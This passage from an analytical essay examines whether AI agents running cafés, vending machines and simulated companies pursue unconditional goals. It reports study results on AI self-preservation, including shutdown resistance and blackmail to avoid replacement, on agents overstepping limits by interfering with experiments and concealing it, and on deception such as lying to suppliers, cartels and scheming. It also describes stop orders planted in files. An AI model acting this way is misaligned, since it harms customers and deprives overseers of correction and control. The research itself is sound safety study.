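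Ordering food every day went much worse. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of tinned ones for the sandwiches. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Willison (2026) recounts in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that the staff put the strangest purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. Mona also sometimes ordered bread too late to make sandwiches.

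Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text the model could take in. An agent with that problem may keep the same instruction for months and still be unable to carry out a plan that depends on remembering last week's purchases.

Mona's longest commitment, a three-year fixed-price electricity contract, solved an immediate problem. Many Swedish businesses asked it to identify itself with BankID, a digital identity that an AI agent can't get. According to Vedomosti, Mona signed with a supplier that didn't ask for BankID instead of finding the cheapest one. A wish to have the lights on at opening would explain the contract as well as a three-year plan would. The contract will still bind Andon Labs if it replaces Mona next month. A ban on contracts that run past the end of an agent's mandate is meant to prevent this.

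By 12 May, the café had sold about $5,700 of food and drink, and Mona had spent more than $16,000 of a budget that Landymore puts at $21,000. A screen on the café wall showed a higher starting budget of 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000. In June it showed only 18,486 kronor left, as a visitor noted in Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). By then, Mona had lost nearly 94% of its money in under three months.

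The café stayed open anyway. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that most days in November brought fewer than ten purchases, and that on many of them the model's running fees matched or exceeded the day's takings. With so few sales, 18,486 kronor could hardly have paid two baristas from June to November. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Andon Labs was willing to absorb the losses to learn from the experiment. A fixed budget stops work only if the principal refuses to add to it, and Andon Labs had a reason other than profit to keep paying. PBS reported in the spring that it was unclear how long the experiment would last.

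During these months Andon Labs replaced the model behind Mona, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Under Gemini, the agent spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000. After the switch, it began cutting orders. This suggests that what the agent pursued in practice depended on the model's dispositions as well as on the instruction. But the café was nearly out of money when GPT-5.5 took over, and any careful model might have cut orders at that stage.

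Mona eventually cut too much. It had noticed in the summer that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, and by November, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, it had stopped ordering any fresh food. The only food left was a sealed chocolate ball that kept at room temperature. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat and left, some of them saying they would never come back.

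This looks like the kind of mismatch Soares warned about, with Mona pursuing low waste instead of profit. But the same behavior would result if Mona wrote "no fresh food" in its notes in July and kept following that rule. The staff could test which explanation is right by deleting the note and telling Mona to order cinnamon buns. If Mona ordered them and kept ordering them, the note was the cause. If it agreed but cut the order again within a week, a more lasting disposition would be a better explanation. None of the accounts describes Mona resisting a correction of this kind.

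### Vending machines, real and simulated

Andon Labs started with smaller businesses. In Project Vend, it worked with Anthropic to put Claude in charge of a vending machine in Anthropic's office. To the lab's surprise, its office machines sold metal cubes as well as drinks and sandwiches, Vedomosti reports. A related trial in a newspaper's offices had one agent run a large vending kiosk and another act as chief executive. They started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. These purchases ruined the business, according to Futurism, so supervision by a second agent was evidently not enough to keep it going.

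The lab also built a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model manages stock, orders and prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers. In the second version, some suppliers work against the model's interests. The score is an average over five simulated years, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a version called the Arena, several models run rival machines.

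Some models behave badly in these simulations. According to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company's GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied customers refunds. Altman had an obvious interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than other recent Claude models but scored much worse than Opus 4.7. According to Distill Intelligence's summary of the lab's findings, Claude Fable 5 also underperformed, yet it formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

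In August 2026 the lab published a simulation in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a busy San Francisco street. The models could email one another under pseudonyms, and they began coordinating prices after learning they would be competitors. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

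| Model | Result | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Lost to GPT-5.5 in the Arena | Lied to suppliers and denied refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | Beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena | Clean tactics |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Much worse than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Better than other recent Claude models |
| Claude Fable 5 | Underperformed | Formed cartels in most runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished behind Opus 5 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
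| Claude Opus 5 | Highest average balance in the August test | Coordinated prices with rivals |

Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models made more money. The results in the table give only mixed support for that pattern. Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessor and earned less, but GPT-5.5 won without cheating, and Fable 5 did poorly despite forming cartels. The tests also differ in their rules and rivals, so the rows don't form a single ranking.

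An agent that refuses a refund to protect its balance is treating the customer as an obstacle to profit. This supports one part of Soares's argument, that an agent skilled at getting past obstacles will apply that skill to people. But the customer isn't the agent's principal. A dishonest human manager might cheat customers every day and still hand over the keys when the owner closed the shop. An unscrupulous agent trying to follow an instruction to make money would be enough to explain the lies and the cartels. The models may also have fewer qualms about cheating customers they think are fictional.

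Fable 5 formed cartels in the simulation. In July it was also the model behind Luna, the manager of the real shop, when Luna told a late employee "no stress, get here safe". Luna had no rival shopkeepers emailing it about prices, so it didn't have the same opportunity to collude. Still, if Fable 5 had a fixed goal of maximising profit in every business it ran, we would expect Luna to have been a firmer manager. The model's conduct seems to depend heavily on its role and setting.

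The vending task is long, but it ends after a year, so it tells us little about how an agent behaves when its work has no end date. Language models also play some of the suppliers, and these suppliers may reward an agent for promises that no real business would believe.

### A software company with 500 days to run

Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) make that criticism of Vending-Bench in *CEO-BENCH*, and their own simulation relies almost entirely on fixed rules. An agent runs a fictional software company, NovaMind, for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund product development and negotiate with large clients, using 34 tools and a database of the company's records. It can't see directly how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Over time, competitors improve and customers become more demanding. The run ends if the company's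 cash falls below zero. Otherwise, the score is the cash left at the end.

Chen and colleagues ran each of sixteen models three times, at the highest reasoning setting available and without human help. The table shows some of the results.

| Agent | Runs that ended in bankruptcy | Cash at the end of the best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
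| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | Bankrupt by day 59 |
| A fixed set of rules | Not reported | $15.8 million |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with, and each also went bankrupt at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs failed at around day 190. Three other models never went bankrupt, but all lost most of their money.

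When a business was going badly, the models reacted differently. Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly chose to spend less, wait and protect its cash, and it finished its best run with about $71,000. Fable 5 kept revising its plans until late in its best run. Its notes included contingency plans, and its programs forecast how much cash would remain if more customers left than expected. Soares thinks long work requires this sort of replanning. But the agent was following an instruction that covered the whole 500 days, so the replanning doesn't show that it wanted NovaMind to make money after that.

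The agents' setup also gave their instructions a large role. At the start of each simulated week, the harness cleared the record of the agent's actions, leaving only its standing instructions and a file of notes that it could edit. Fable 5 therefore reread its instructions about seventy times. This rereading could explain why it persisted for 500 days, even if it had no goal that would have remained without the instructions.

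Chen and colleagues also ran Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in popular programming harnesses. Both models took far fewer steps per simulated day and did worse. The researchers suspect that the harnesses' built-in software engineering instructions were responsible. If so, changing the surrounding text was enough to make the models much less persistent at business. That fits the idea that their persistence comes largely from what they are told to do, although other differences between the harnesses could also explain the result.

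#### Running down the company before the last day

The top models made their money in ways that would alarm an owner who planned to keep the company. Opus 4.8 built a large customer base, then shifted towards extracting money from it, and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers even faster, gradually wound its customer base down to zero by day 420, and finished with $11.3 million in the bank.

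Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. But in a program it wrote on day 469, it assumed that weekly operations spending would fall from $35,000 in week 68 to $14,000 in week 71, just before the end.

This resembles the final spending spree of Grüne's investor. The score gave the agents no credit for customers who would still be paying on day 501, so they had little reason to keep a customer once doing so cost more than the customer would bring in by the deadline. Some customers may also have been lost by mistake, since day 420 is early to have none left, and competitors' improvements would have driven some away whatever the agent did. Still, a principal who sets a fixed term and judges an agent only by its bank balance may get back a business with no customers.

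Chen and colleagues also tried a much shorter term of 50 days, but the agents did no better. No model they tested ended with more than its starting cash. They conclude that today's models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal. But 50 days may also be too short for a company with no customers to earn back what it spends to attract them.

#### Why a fixed set of rules beat every model

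The last entry in the table is the most surprising, because a set of rules that did not use a language model ended with more money than any of the sixteen models. The rules kept prices fixed, concentrated advertising and product development on a few groups of customers, and adjusted the company's computing capacity to recent use. The strategy stayed the same throughout.

Soares said that nobody could write a complete plan for such work in advance, yet here a short list of rules did better than agents that replanned every week. This is weaker evidence than it first appears against the view that success at long work requires flexible pursuit of a result, because Chen and colleagues chose the rules by trying different settings in the simulator and keeping the best. People had searched for what worked before the run that appears in the table, and a real shop owner couldn't do the same, because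 she can't repeat the same 500 days until she finds the right prices.

The simulation also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors, which are sources of many of the surprises that make flexible planning useful. The rules' success shows that a person can make some of the decisions in advance when the world is predictable enough. NovaMind's world did change, but in patterns that the rules could handle.

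### Research projects and research programmes

A research programme continues after any one project ends, because answering one question usually raises others. The automated research described earlier consisted of individual projects. Nijkamp and colleagues, for example, chose the result that their agent reproduced. The agent had room to decide how to do the work, but it didn't have to decide what to study next.

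*Agentic-imodels* gave its agent something closer to an indefinite assignment, with no set stopping point, but the researchers had already chosen the score it should try to improve. The harness prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped, so it supplied some of the persistence that an observer might have credited to the agent. An agent with a strongly held goal of raising that score wouldn't have needed the prompting.

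Putting an agent in charge of a research programme would mean letting it drop a line of research that had stopped being promising, or replace a score that no longer measured anything useful. Its choices would then be better evidence of what it was trying to achieve. An agent that cares about the science and one that is simply following instructions will both try to raise a score that researchers have chosen, but they might choose quite different questions if they set the priorities themselves. This freedom would also make the work harder to supervise, because a funder who didn't know which questions were worth asking would struggle to tell a good choice from one that mainly gave the agent more to do.

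### Software that runs a plant for years

Rolling-horizon controllers worked without an end date in chemical plants and oil refineries long before AI agents ran shops. Engineers set each controller's objective and limits, such as a maximum temperature, and it can act only through the valves, pumps and heaters they have connected to it.

Such a controller meets Soares's thin definition of wanting, since it brings the plant back towards the same state after many different disturbances. It also does an endless job well. But it can't plan to stop the operator from replacing it, however far ahead it predicts, because its model of the plant includes temperatures, pressures and flows but not the operator.

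A supporter of Soares could reply that this work is too narrow to count. The engineers have already worked out how the plant behaves, so the controller never has to invent a new way of reaching its target. An agent in charge of a data centre might have to do that if a cooling pump failed and no spare was available. It would need to know about suppliers, repair crews and the operator's budget, and to contact people to get the pump fixed. These abilities would make it more useful in an emergency than a conventional controller, but they would also let it understand that the operator was thinking of replacing it and write to her about it.

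## Whether agents stop when the assignment is withdrawn

The most direct way to tell a revocable objective from an unconditional one is to withdraw the assignment and see whether the agent stops. Researchers have run versions of this test many thousands of times, nearly always on agents partway through a short task. The best current models almost always stop if they can check that the order is genuine. Some other models don't, and several leading models of 2025 often didn't, so the dispute is mainly about why some agents keep going.

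An agent that keeps working after an order to stop may have an unconditional objective. Or it may have a habit of finishing tasks because its training rewarded finished work. It may also be unsure whether the order to stop overrides the assignment, or suspect that the situation is invented and play the role it thinks is expected. An agent with a habit of finishing should stop readily once the work is done. A confused agent should stop once its principal says that the order to stop comes first, and a role-playing agent should resist less as the situation becomes more ordinary. An agent with an unconditional objective should keep working despite clear orders in ordinary settings, and it should resist most when stopping would set the objective back most.

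### Stop orders in the middle of a task

The newest results come from *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). Its co-authors include Thornley, who proposed the agent with no preference about how long its job lasts. The researchers interrupted records of coding agents at work, inserted an order to stop, and noted what a model did next. They tested seven models on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six kinds of order and ten points of interruption, for a total of 63,000 tests. A hundred tasks came from two standard collections of test problems, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and the other fifty were sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations with coding agents. The model could stop, postpone or refuse, and before choosing it could ask for a check that the order carried the trusted operator's digital signature.

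On average, the models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of tests on any of the three. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench.

Five of the six orders told the agent to stop. The sixth only reported that the team that had asked for the work had cancelled it and wouldn't use the agent's changes. This order comes closest to withdrawing an assignment, and it produced the fewest failures in each of the three collections, as we would expect if the agent's objective were revocable. But the message also made finishing look pointless, so even an agent determined to get its repair accepted, whatever the team wanted, might have stopped.

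A warning that the agent had nearly used up its computing budget worked less well, although it included an order to stop at once. On SWE-bench it produced the most failures of any order, at 1.5%. One model, Kimi K3, treated the order as a deadline and replied that it needed to apply its repair quickly before the budget ran out.

Some agents carried on even after the check confirmed that the order was genuine, in roughly 0.9% of all SWE-chat tests, 0.4% of Terminal-Bench tests and 0.2% of SWE-bench tests. These cases are harder to attribute to doubts about who sent the order, but not all of them are defiance. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures whose stated reasons Biyani and colleagues classified, the agent agreed to stop without asking for more time but then chose the "postpone" action, which looks more like a mistake than a refusal.

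Other failures are consistent with a habit of finishing tasks. In one, Kimi confirmed that a shutdown order was genuine, then postponed the shutdown because it had completed a repair but not yet submitted it. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the record to 1.2% near the end, and agents more often explained that they were nearly done. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked in the middle instead. An agent running a shop could say on almost any day that it was nearly done with a delivery or a tax return.

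### Whether the order is genuine

Before they added the signature check, Biyani and colleagues gave the agent the same orders as plain text, which it could not verify. They also hid stop orders, which an agent should ignore, in files and search results that the agent would read as part of its work. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Carried on after an order it could check | Carried on after an order it could not check | Stopped for an order hidden in a file |
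|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the orders to stop when there was no check that they were real, but obeyed all of them when there was. If it had been protecting an unconditional objective, confirming that an order was real should have given it no reason to comply. Its record with hidden orders also suggests that it was guarding against impostors. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom ignored a real order, but almost anyone who could get it to read a file could have stopped it.

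The signature may not fully explain why more agents stopped. The instructions that introduced it also named the trusted operator and listed stopping among the available actions, and either could have made stopping seem more acceptable. A shop owner should agree with her agent beforehand on how it will recognise an order from her, and she should also check that it has stopped. In the tests without a signature, 77% of the agents that failed to stop continued the task without refusing or asking for a delay.

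### What clearer instructions changed

The best-known experiment on stopping is a 2025 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. As Thorstad describes the design, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned the model that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

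An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if that interfered with its task brought the rate to 67%. It fell to 2% only when the prompt said the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction". We would expect these large drops if the models had been unsure which instruction ranked higher. Grok 4's behavior is harder to explain this way, because it still resisted 67% of the time when given wording that most people would find clear.

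*The Law of Stop* (2026) quotes Palisade's finding that most models became more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt rather than the user's message. The system prompt holds the standing instructions written by whoever sets up the agent. Under OpenAI's published ranking, a business's standing instructions outrank a user's request, so moving the instruction to the system prompt should have given it more weight. Evidently most of these models weren't applying such a ranking reliably. An owner can't assume that a stopping rule will prevail just because she has put it in the system prompt.

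Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) describes a similar set-up, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro in each condition. It used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next action was the command that would shut it down.

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Told only to do the maths | 7% |
| Also told to allow a shutdown | 84% |
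| Also told that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown ordered after the maths | 100% |

When the model had permission to shut down but didn't do so immediately, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. The last row also suggests that unfinished work was the reason for the resistance, because the same vague instructions caused none once the maths was over. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three conditions.

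These are good reasons to doubt that the models had a general drive to survive. Palisade's researchers also attribute the resistance to unfinished tasks, and they titled the published version of their paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. But the two most reassuring conditions are less reassuring for indefinite assignments. An owner can't wait until the shop's agent has handed in all its work before dismissing it. And Google DeepMind tested the threat to wipe the model only alongside its clearest instructions, which had already produced perfect compliance. The models still complied under the threat, but the test can't show whether the threat would have increased resistance to a vague order.

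A critic commenting on the DeepMind post disagreed that unclear instructions were the explanation. The critic argued that the models did reason that being shut down would stop them from achieving their goal, as theories of instrumental goals predict, but that for now they prioritize following explicit instructions. The critic expected such reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. A defender replied that they saw evidence only of reasoning about the task at hand, not of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

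The distinction matters less to a shop owner than it might seem, because an agent that resists shutdown only for the sake of its current task will have a current task every day for years. The models did give way once they knew the shutdown came first, which would protect her. An agent with a revocable objective might resist shutdown if nobody had told it clearly what counted as revoking the objective. However, in a February 2026 follow-up that put a model in control of a robot, Palisade Research found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

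### Threats of replacement and conflicting goals

In these experiments the agent mostly loses a chance to finish something. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* experiments of 2025 gave agents more to lose. In the scenario Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 had access to fictional company emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

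Anthropic's researchers separately varied whether the company's plans conflicted with the agent's goal and whether the agent faced replacement. Each condition made harmful conduct more likely, and some models used blackmail when they faced replacement without any goal conflict. Neither a habit of finishing tasks nor a clash between instructions explains that result well. An unconditional objective doesn't explain it well either if the replacement would pursue the same goal just as ably. The remaining explanations are that the models preferred to stay in operation, or that they played the role of a threatened machine because the story seemed to call for it.

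*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also reports less risky behaviour on the model's own initiative than with Sonnet 4.6. That measure is much broader than whether a model stops when told to.

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute tried to separate these causes more carefully in *Propensity Inference* (2026). They varied twelve features of a scene independently across 23 models and eleven simulated settings, collecting 628,653 samples. In one setting, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages finds a recommendation to discontinue the assistant and can hide it from her. Giving the agent a goal and creating a conflict between its goals and people's were among the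 changes with the largest effects. In cases where either change had a clear effect on a given model in a given setting, it increased misconduct 92% of the time. Threats to the agent had less consistent effects.

Whether the misconduct would work made little difference to the models' behavior. An agent with an unconditional objective should misbehave mainly when doing so would help achieve it, so this counts against reading the behavior as determined pursuit of a goal. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that models respond more to the prominent parts of a story than to consequences. They add that the cues about whether an action would succeed were subtler than the threats and conflicts in the scenarios, so the models may have missed those cues.

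Some of the effect of conflicting goals may also have an innocent explanation. In the strongest cases, recent Claude models didn't send an email their user had asked for, but they often asked the user for clarification first, as a careful human assistant might have done. The first versions of the scenes typically produced no misconduct, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. They did this across randomly chosen conditions to keep the comparison fair, but the scenes are still unlike ordinary work.

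*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven routine computer jobs designed to avoid dramatic scenarios. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. In one job, the agent had to submit some analyses before the operator retired the machine it was using, and the shortcut was to interfere with the retirement. Agents took a shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

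Blocking the approved procedure had by far the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Describing the stakes as critical made no difference, and adding that they were existential didn't increase shortcuts either. Agents took permitted shortcuts much less often when these didn't help with the task, so they were mostly trying to get the job done. In 74 of the 83 cases that a review of the records confirmed, they had tried the approved procedure first.

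In a follow-up with the two Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the approved procedure, and the models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck. The result suggests that a principal can help by giving an agent an approved option for when it can't proceed as instructed. An owner who closes her shop could likewise tell the agent what to do about deliveries already on their way, so that it can stop without leaving them unhandled.

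### Goals the agent never had or never lost

The comparison between agents with and without an assigned goal goes back at least to December 2024, when Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gave some agents strongly worded instructions to pursue a goal and gave others no such instruction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues classify that work as "strongly nudged" and treat it more as evidence of what models could do than of what they tend to do.

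In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on a larger scale, with 400 scenarios and five agents. An explicit long-term goal, such as self-preservation or gaining influence, increased covert misconduct more than anything else they varied. Some agents misbehaved even without such a goal. Pressure, such as a threat of decommissioning, often led agents to reason about misconduct without acting on it.

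The size of the goal's effect is uncertain because of how the researchers chose their scenarios. They ran each scenario with a long-term goal and a hint to pursue it, and kept it only if at least one trial agent misbehaved. Some of those agents will have misbehaved by chance, so misbehavior rates would tend to fall in any later version, including one without the goal. Järviniemi and colleagues warn about this kind of error.

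These studies compare agents that have a goal in their instructions with agents that never had it. If misconduct is more common in the first group, the instruction probably contributed to it, but the comparison doesn't show whether agents stop when the principal withdraws the instruction. The instruction could also have given an agent an unconditional objective, which it would keep pursuing after the withdrawal.

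Agents may also disobey for reasons unrelated to the assigned objective. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, an agent had to run an AI experiment after the project's leader had overruled its objections about the welfare of the model under study. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. Eleven other models, run 20 times each, concealed an intervention only once in total, though most intervened openly in some runs. In another simulation, GPT-5.5 warned investors about a suspected fraud after its user had told it to take no further action.

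Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so the rates are little guide to ordinary use. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. But the cases show that removing the profit objective might not be enough to make an agent hand over the shop. The agent might think that closing would wrong the Saturday assistant, and act on that belief.

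Role-play is hard to rule out in any of this work. In the Google DeepMind experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. The figure was 89% for the runs in which it failed to comply despite having received permission beforehand to shut down. The SWE-chat results are less open to this objection. Two other models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. Their average rating was 0.79 for the SWE-chat transcripts, even with the stop order included, and 0.81 for real transcripts in a comparison set, so they did not appear to distinguish the two. Qwen still failed to stop in 6.1% of the SWE-chat tests.

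### Testing an agent that has been in charge for months

None of these experiments withdraws an assignment from an agent that has worked on it for months. Biyani and colleagues used only software tasks, recorded only an agent's immediate response, and blocked any commands it tried to run, so they couldn't see whether it would have resumed work later. They note that an agent which manipulated its operator into never issuing the order to stop would get a perfect score. Such an agent could still have a revocable objective. In the simulation about the disputed experiment, Gemini had spent two months on the project according to its instructions, but it had in fact just started and was reading a history somebody had written for it.

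An agent also learns about its real past through notes and files, but these would include half-finished plans, promises to suppliers and rules the agent had made for itself. A researcher inventing two months of history would probably not think of most of these.

This dependence on notes makes the missing experiment easier to run. Researchers could put an agent in charge of a simulated business like NovaMind, with no last day and no final score, and save everything on days 10, 100 and 400. They could then run each saved copy forward hundreds of times, ending the assignment a different way each time. The owner might hand the business to a better or worse manager, or close it while it was profitable or losing money. She might only delete the assignment from the agent's notes, or she might say she was thinking of closing and ask for a report, which the researchers could check against the books.

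The researchers should tell half of the original agents to run the business for as long as the owner wants, and the other half to keep it profitable permanently. Comparing these agents with a new one that has the same accounts but none of the notes would show how much the accumulated history mattered. Every order to an agent should carry a signature the agent can check and state clearly that it takes priority. The researchers should then let each continuation run for several simulated weeks to find out whether any purchases or helper agents continued after the agent had agreed to stop.

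An agent with an unconditional profit objective should resist most when the owner closes a profitable business or hands it to a worse manager, and should welcome a better one. An agent with a habit of finishing its work should ask for time to settle open orders, then stop without objecting, whoever takes over. An agent whose goal is to keep the job for itself should object even to a better manager. If time on the job matters, these differences should be larger on day 400 than on day 10.

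Because the best models fail so rarely, the experiment would need many runs. Even 300 runs without a failure would only rule out a failure rate above about 1%, with 95% confidence. Andon Labs could run a smaller version with real histories by giving copies of Luna's and Mona's notes to agents running a simulated shop and café, then telling the agents to close the businesses.

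## Whether training on long work makes the objective the agent's own

Telling an agent to run a shop "for now" limits its instructions but not what earlier training may have made it want. Suppose developers trained it on thousands of simulated shops, told it each time to make a profit, and rewarded it when it did. It might have learned to follow its instructions, or it might have learned to want shops to prosper. Both kinds of agent would have earned the same reward, because the instruction never changed. The owner of a real shop would see the difference only when she deleted the instruction and the agent that wanted shops to prosper carried on.

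### How reward could produce a lasting goal

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat choices that led to high scores, and each score covers one episode. If each episode is a simulated shop that runs for 90 days, a sale that would have happened on day 91 does not affect the score.

Training therefore discourages an agent from caring about day 91, but only when doing so reduces its reward. Take the earlier refit, which costs 1,000 and adds 20 a day to profit. On day 10 of a 90-day episode, the refit will bring in 1,600 before the episode ends, so an agent that cares only about the episode will go ahead, and so will one that cares about profit forever. On day 80, the refit can bring in only 200. The agent that cares about profit forever loses 800 of reward if it goes ahead, and training then makes it less likely to do so again.

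Longer episodes weaken this correction. The two agents disagree about the refit only during the last 50 days of an episode, which is more than half of a 90-day episode but about 1.4% of a ten-year one.

Developers who wanted shops left in good order might also reward the agent for finished refits, like the owner who gave a handover credit. If the credit were large enough, both agents would refit on day 80, so training would no longer discourage the endless goal in that decision. Without such a credit, training on a score like NovaMind's, which counted only the final cash, would discourage concern for the future but also teach agents to strip a business before handing it over.

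### Goals that reach past the episode

Carlsmith calls the period that training directly pressures a model to care about the "incentivized episode". It can be longer than developers intend. If they revise a January episode's score in spring, perhaps because customers have returned goods, the model has a reason to care about what happens until spring. *Scheming AIs* therefore advises caution about revising rewards. Holding back part of an agent's score until spring might protect an owner from a bad handover, but doing so during training would lengthen the episode in the same way.

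Carlsmith is mainly concerned with *schemers*, models that score well in training to get power later. A wide range of long-term goals could motivate this, since a model with almost any such goal may be better able to achieve it if developers don't change the model. He thinks this gives training several ways to produce such a goal. A model might acquire one naturally, for instance by learning to want profit without learning the limit "until day 90". It might already have a goal that a small adjustment would make long-term. Or a long-term goal might be simpler than other goals that would lead to equally good scores.

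But we can't tell how likely training is to produce a dangerous goal just by counting such goals. Carlsmith points out that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ dangerous goals for every harmless one, a hundred training updates that each halved the remaining possibilities could offset that ratio, provided that training selected against schemers.

Training might work against scheming because scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out why it should score well and keep checking whether to act on its own goal yet. In what Carlsmith regards as a toy calculation, a model that spent ten of its 10,000 reasoning steps on deciding to score well would use 0.1% of its computing for that. Representing a more complicated but harmless goal might take only 0.0001% of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for models that understand their situation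 and pursue goals coherently.

A mistaken goal is easier to catch if it ends with the episode. Carlsmith imagines a model trained for scientific research that has learned to follow its curiosity, even when this means being dishonest. If its goal covers only the present episode, it will follow its curiosity in a test and lose reward, because it has no reason to stop developers from changing it afterwards. If its goal has no end, it has a reason to behave well until the developers stop testing it. A shop agent with an endless profit goal could likewise decline the refit on day 80 to keep the developers from correcting it, in which case training would change its behaviour but not its goal.

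Carlsmith thinks a model is more likely to develop goals that reach past the episode if it is trained on long episodes, or on short ones designed to teach concern for distant results. He expects developers to do this on purpose, because people want help with aims such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year. Safety training can also extend a model's concern past the episode. For example, a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off until a decade after the conversation ends.

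Carlsmith adds that wanting a profitable year is very different from wanting to control the state of the galaxies trillions of years from now. An agent can also care about the future without having an unconditional objective, as the manager who signs a five-year lease does.

### Hubinger's argument about long tasks

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that enough training on jobs such as running a company will produce agents that coherently pursue long-term goals. Companies have a strong economic reason to train models for these jobs, and gathering resources and power helps a model succeed at them. Smaller amounts of this training mostly bring out a character that the model has already learned from text. He expects most agents with long-term goals to pretend to share their developers' aims so that their own goals survive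 training. Rewarding good results then no longer corrects those goals, which can drift anywhere.

In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, the highest of the three routes he considered. In November 2025 he still found it the most concerning, though he thought that current models were mostly well behaved and that developers had not yet done much training of this kind.

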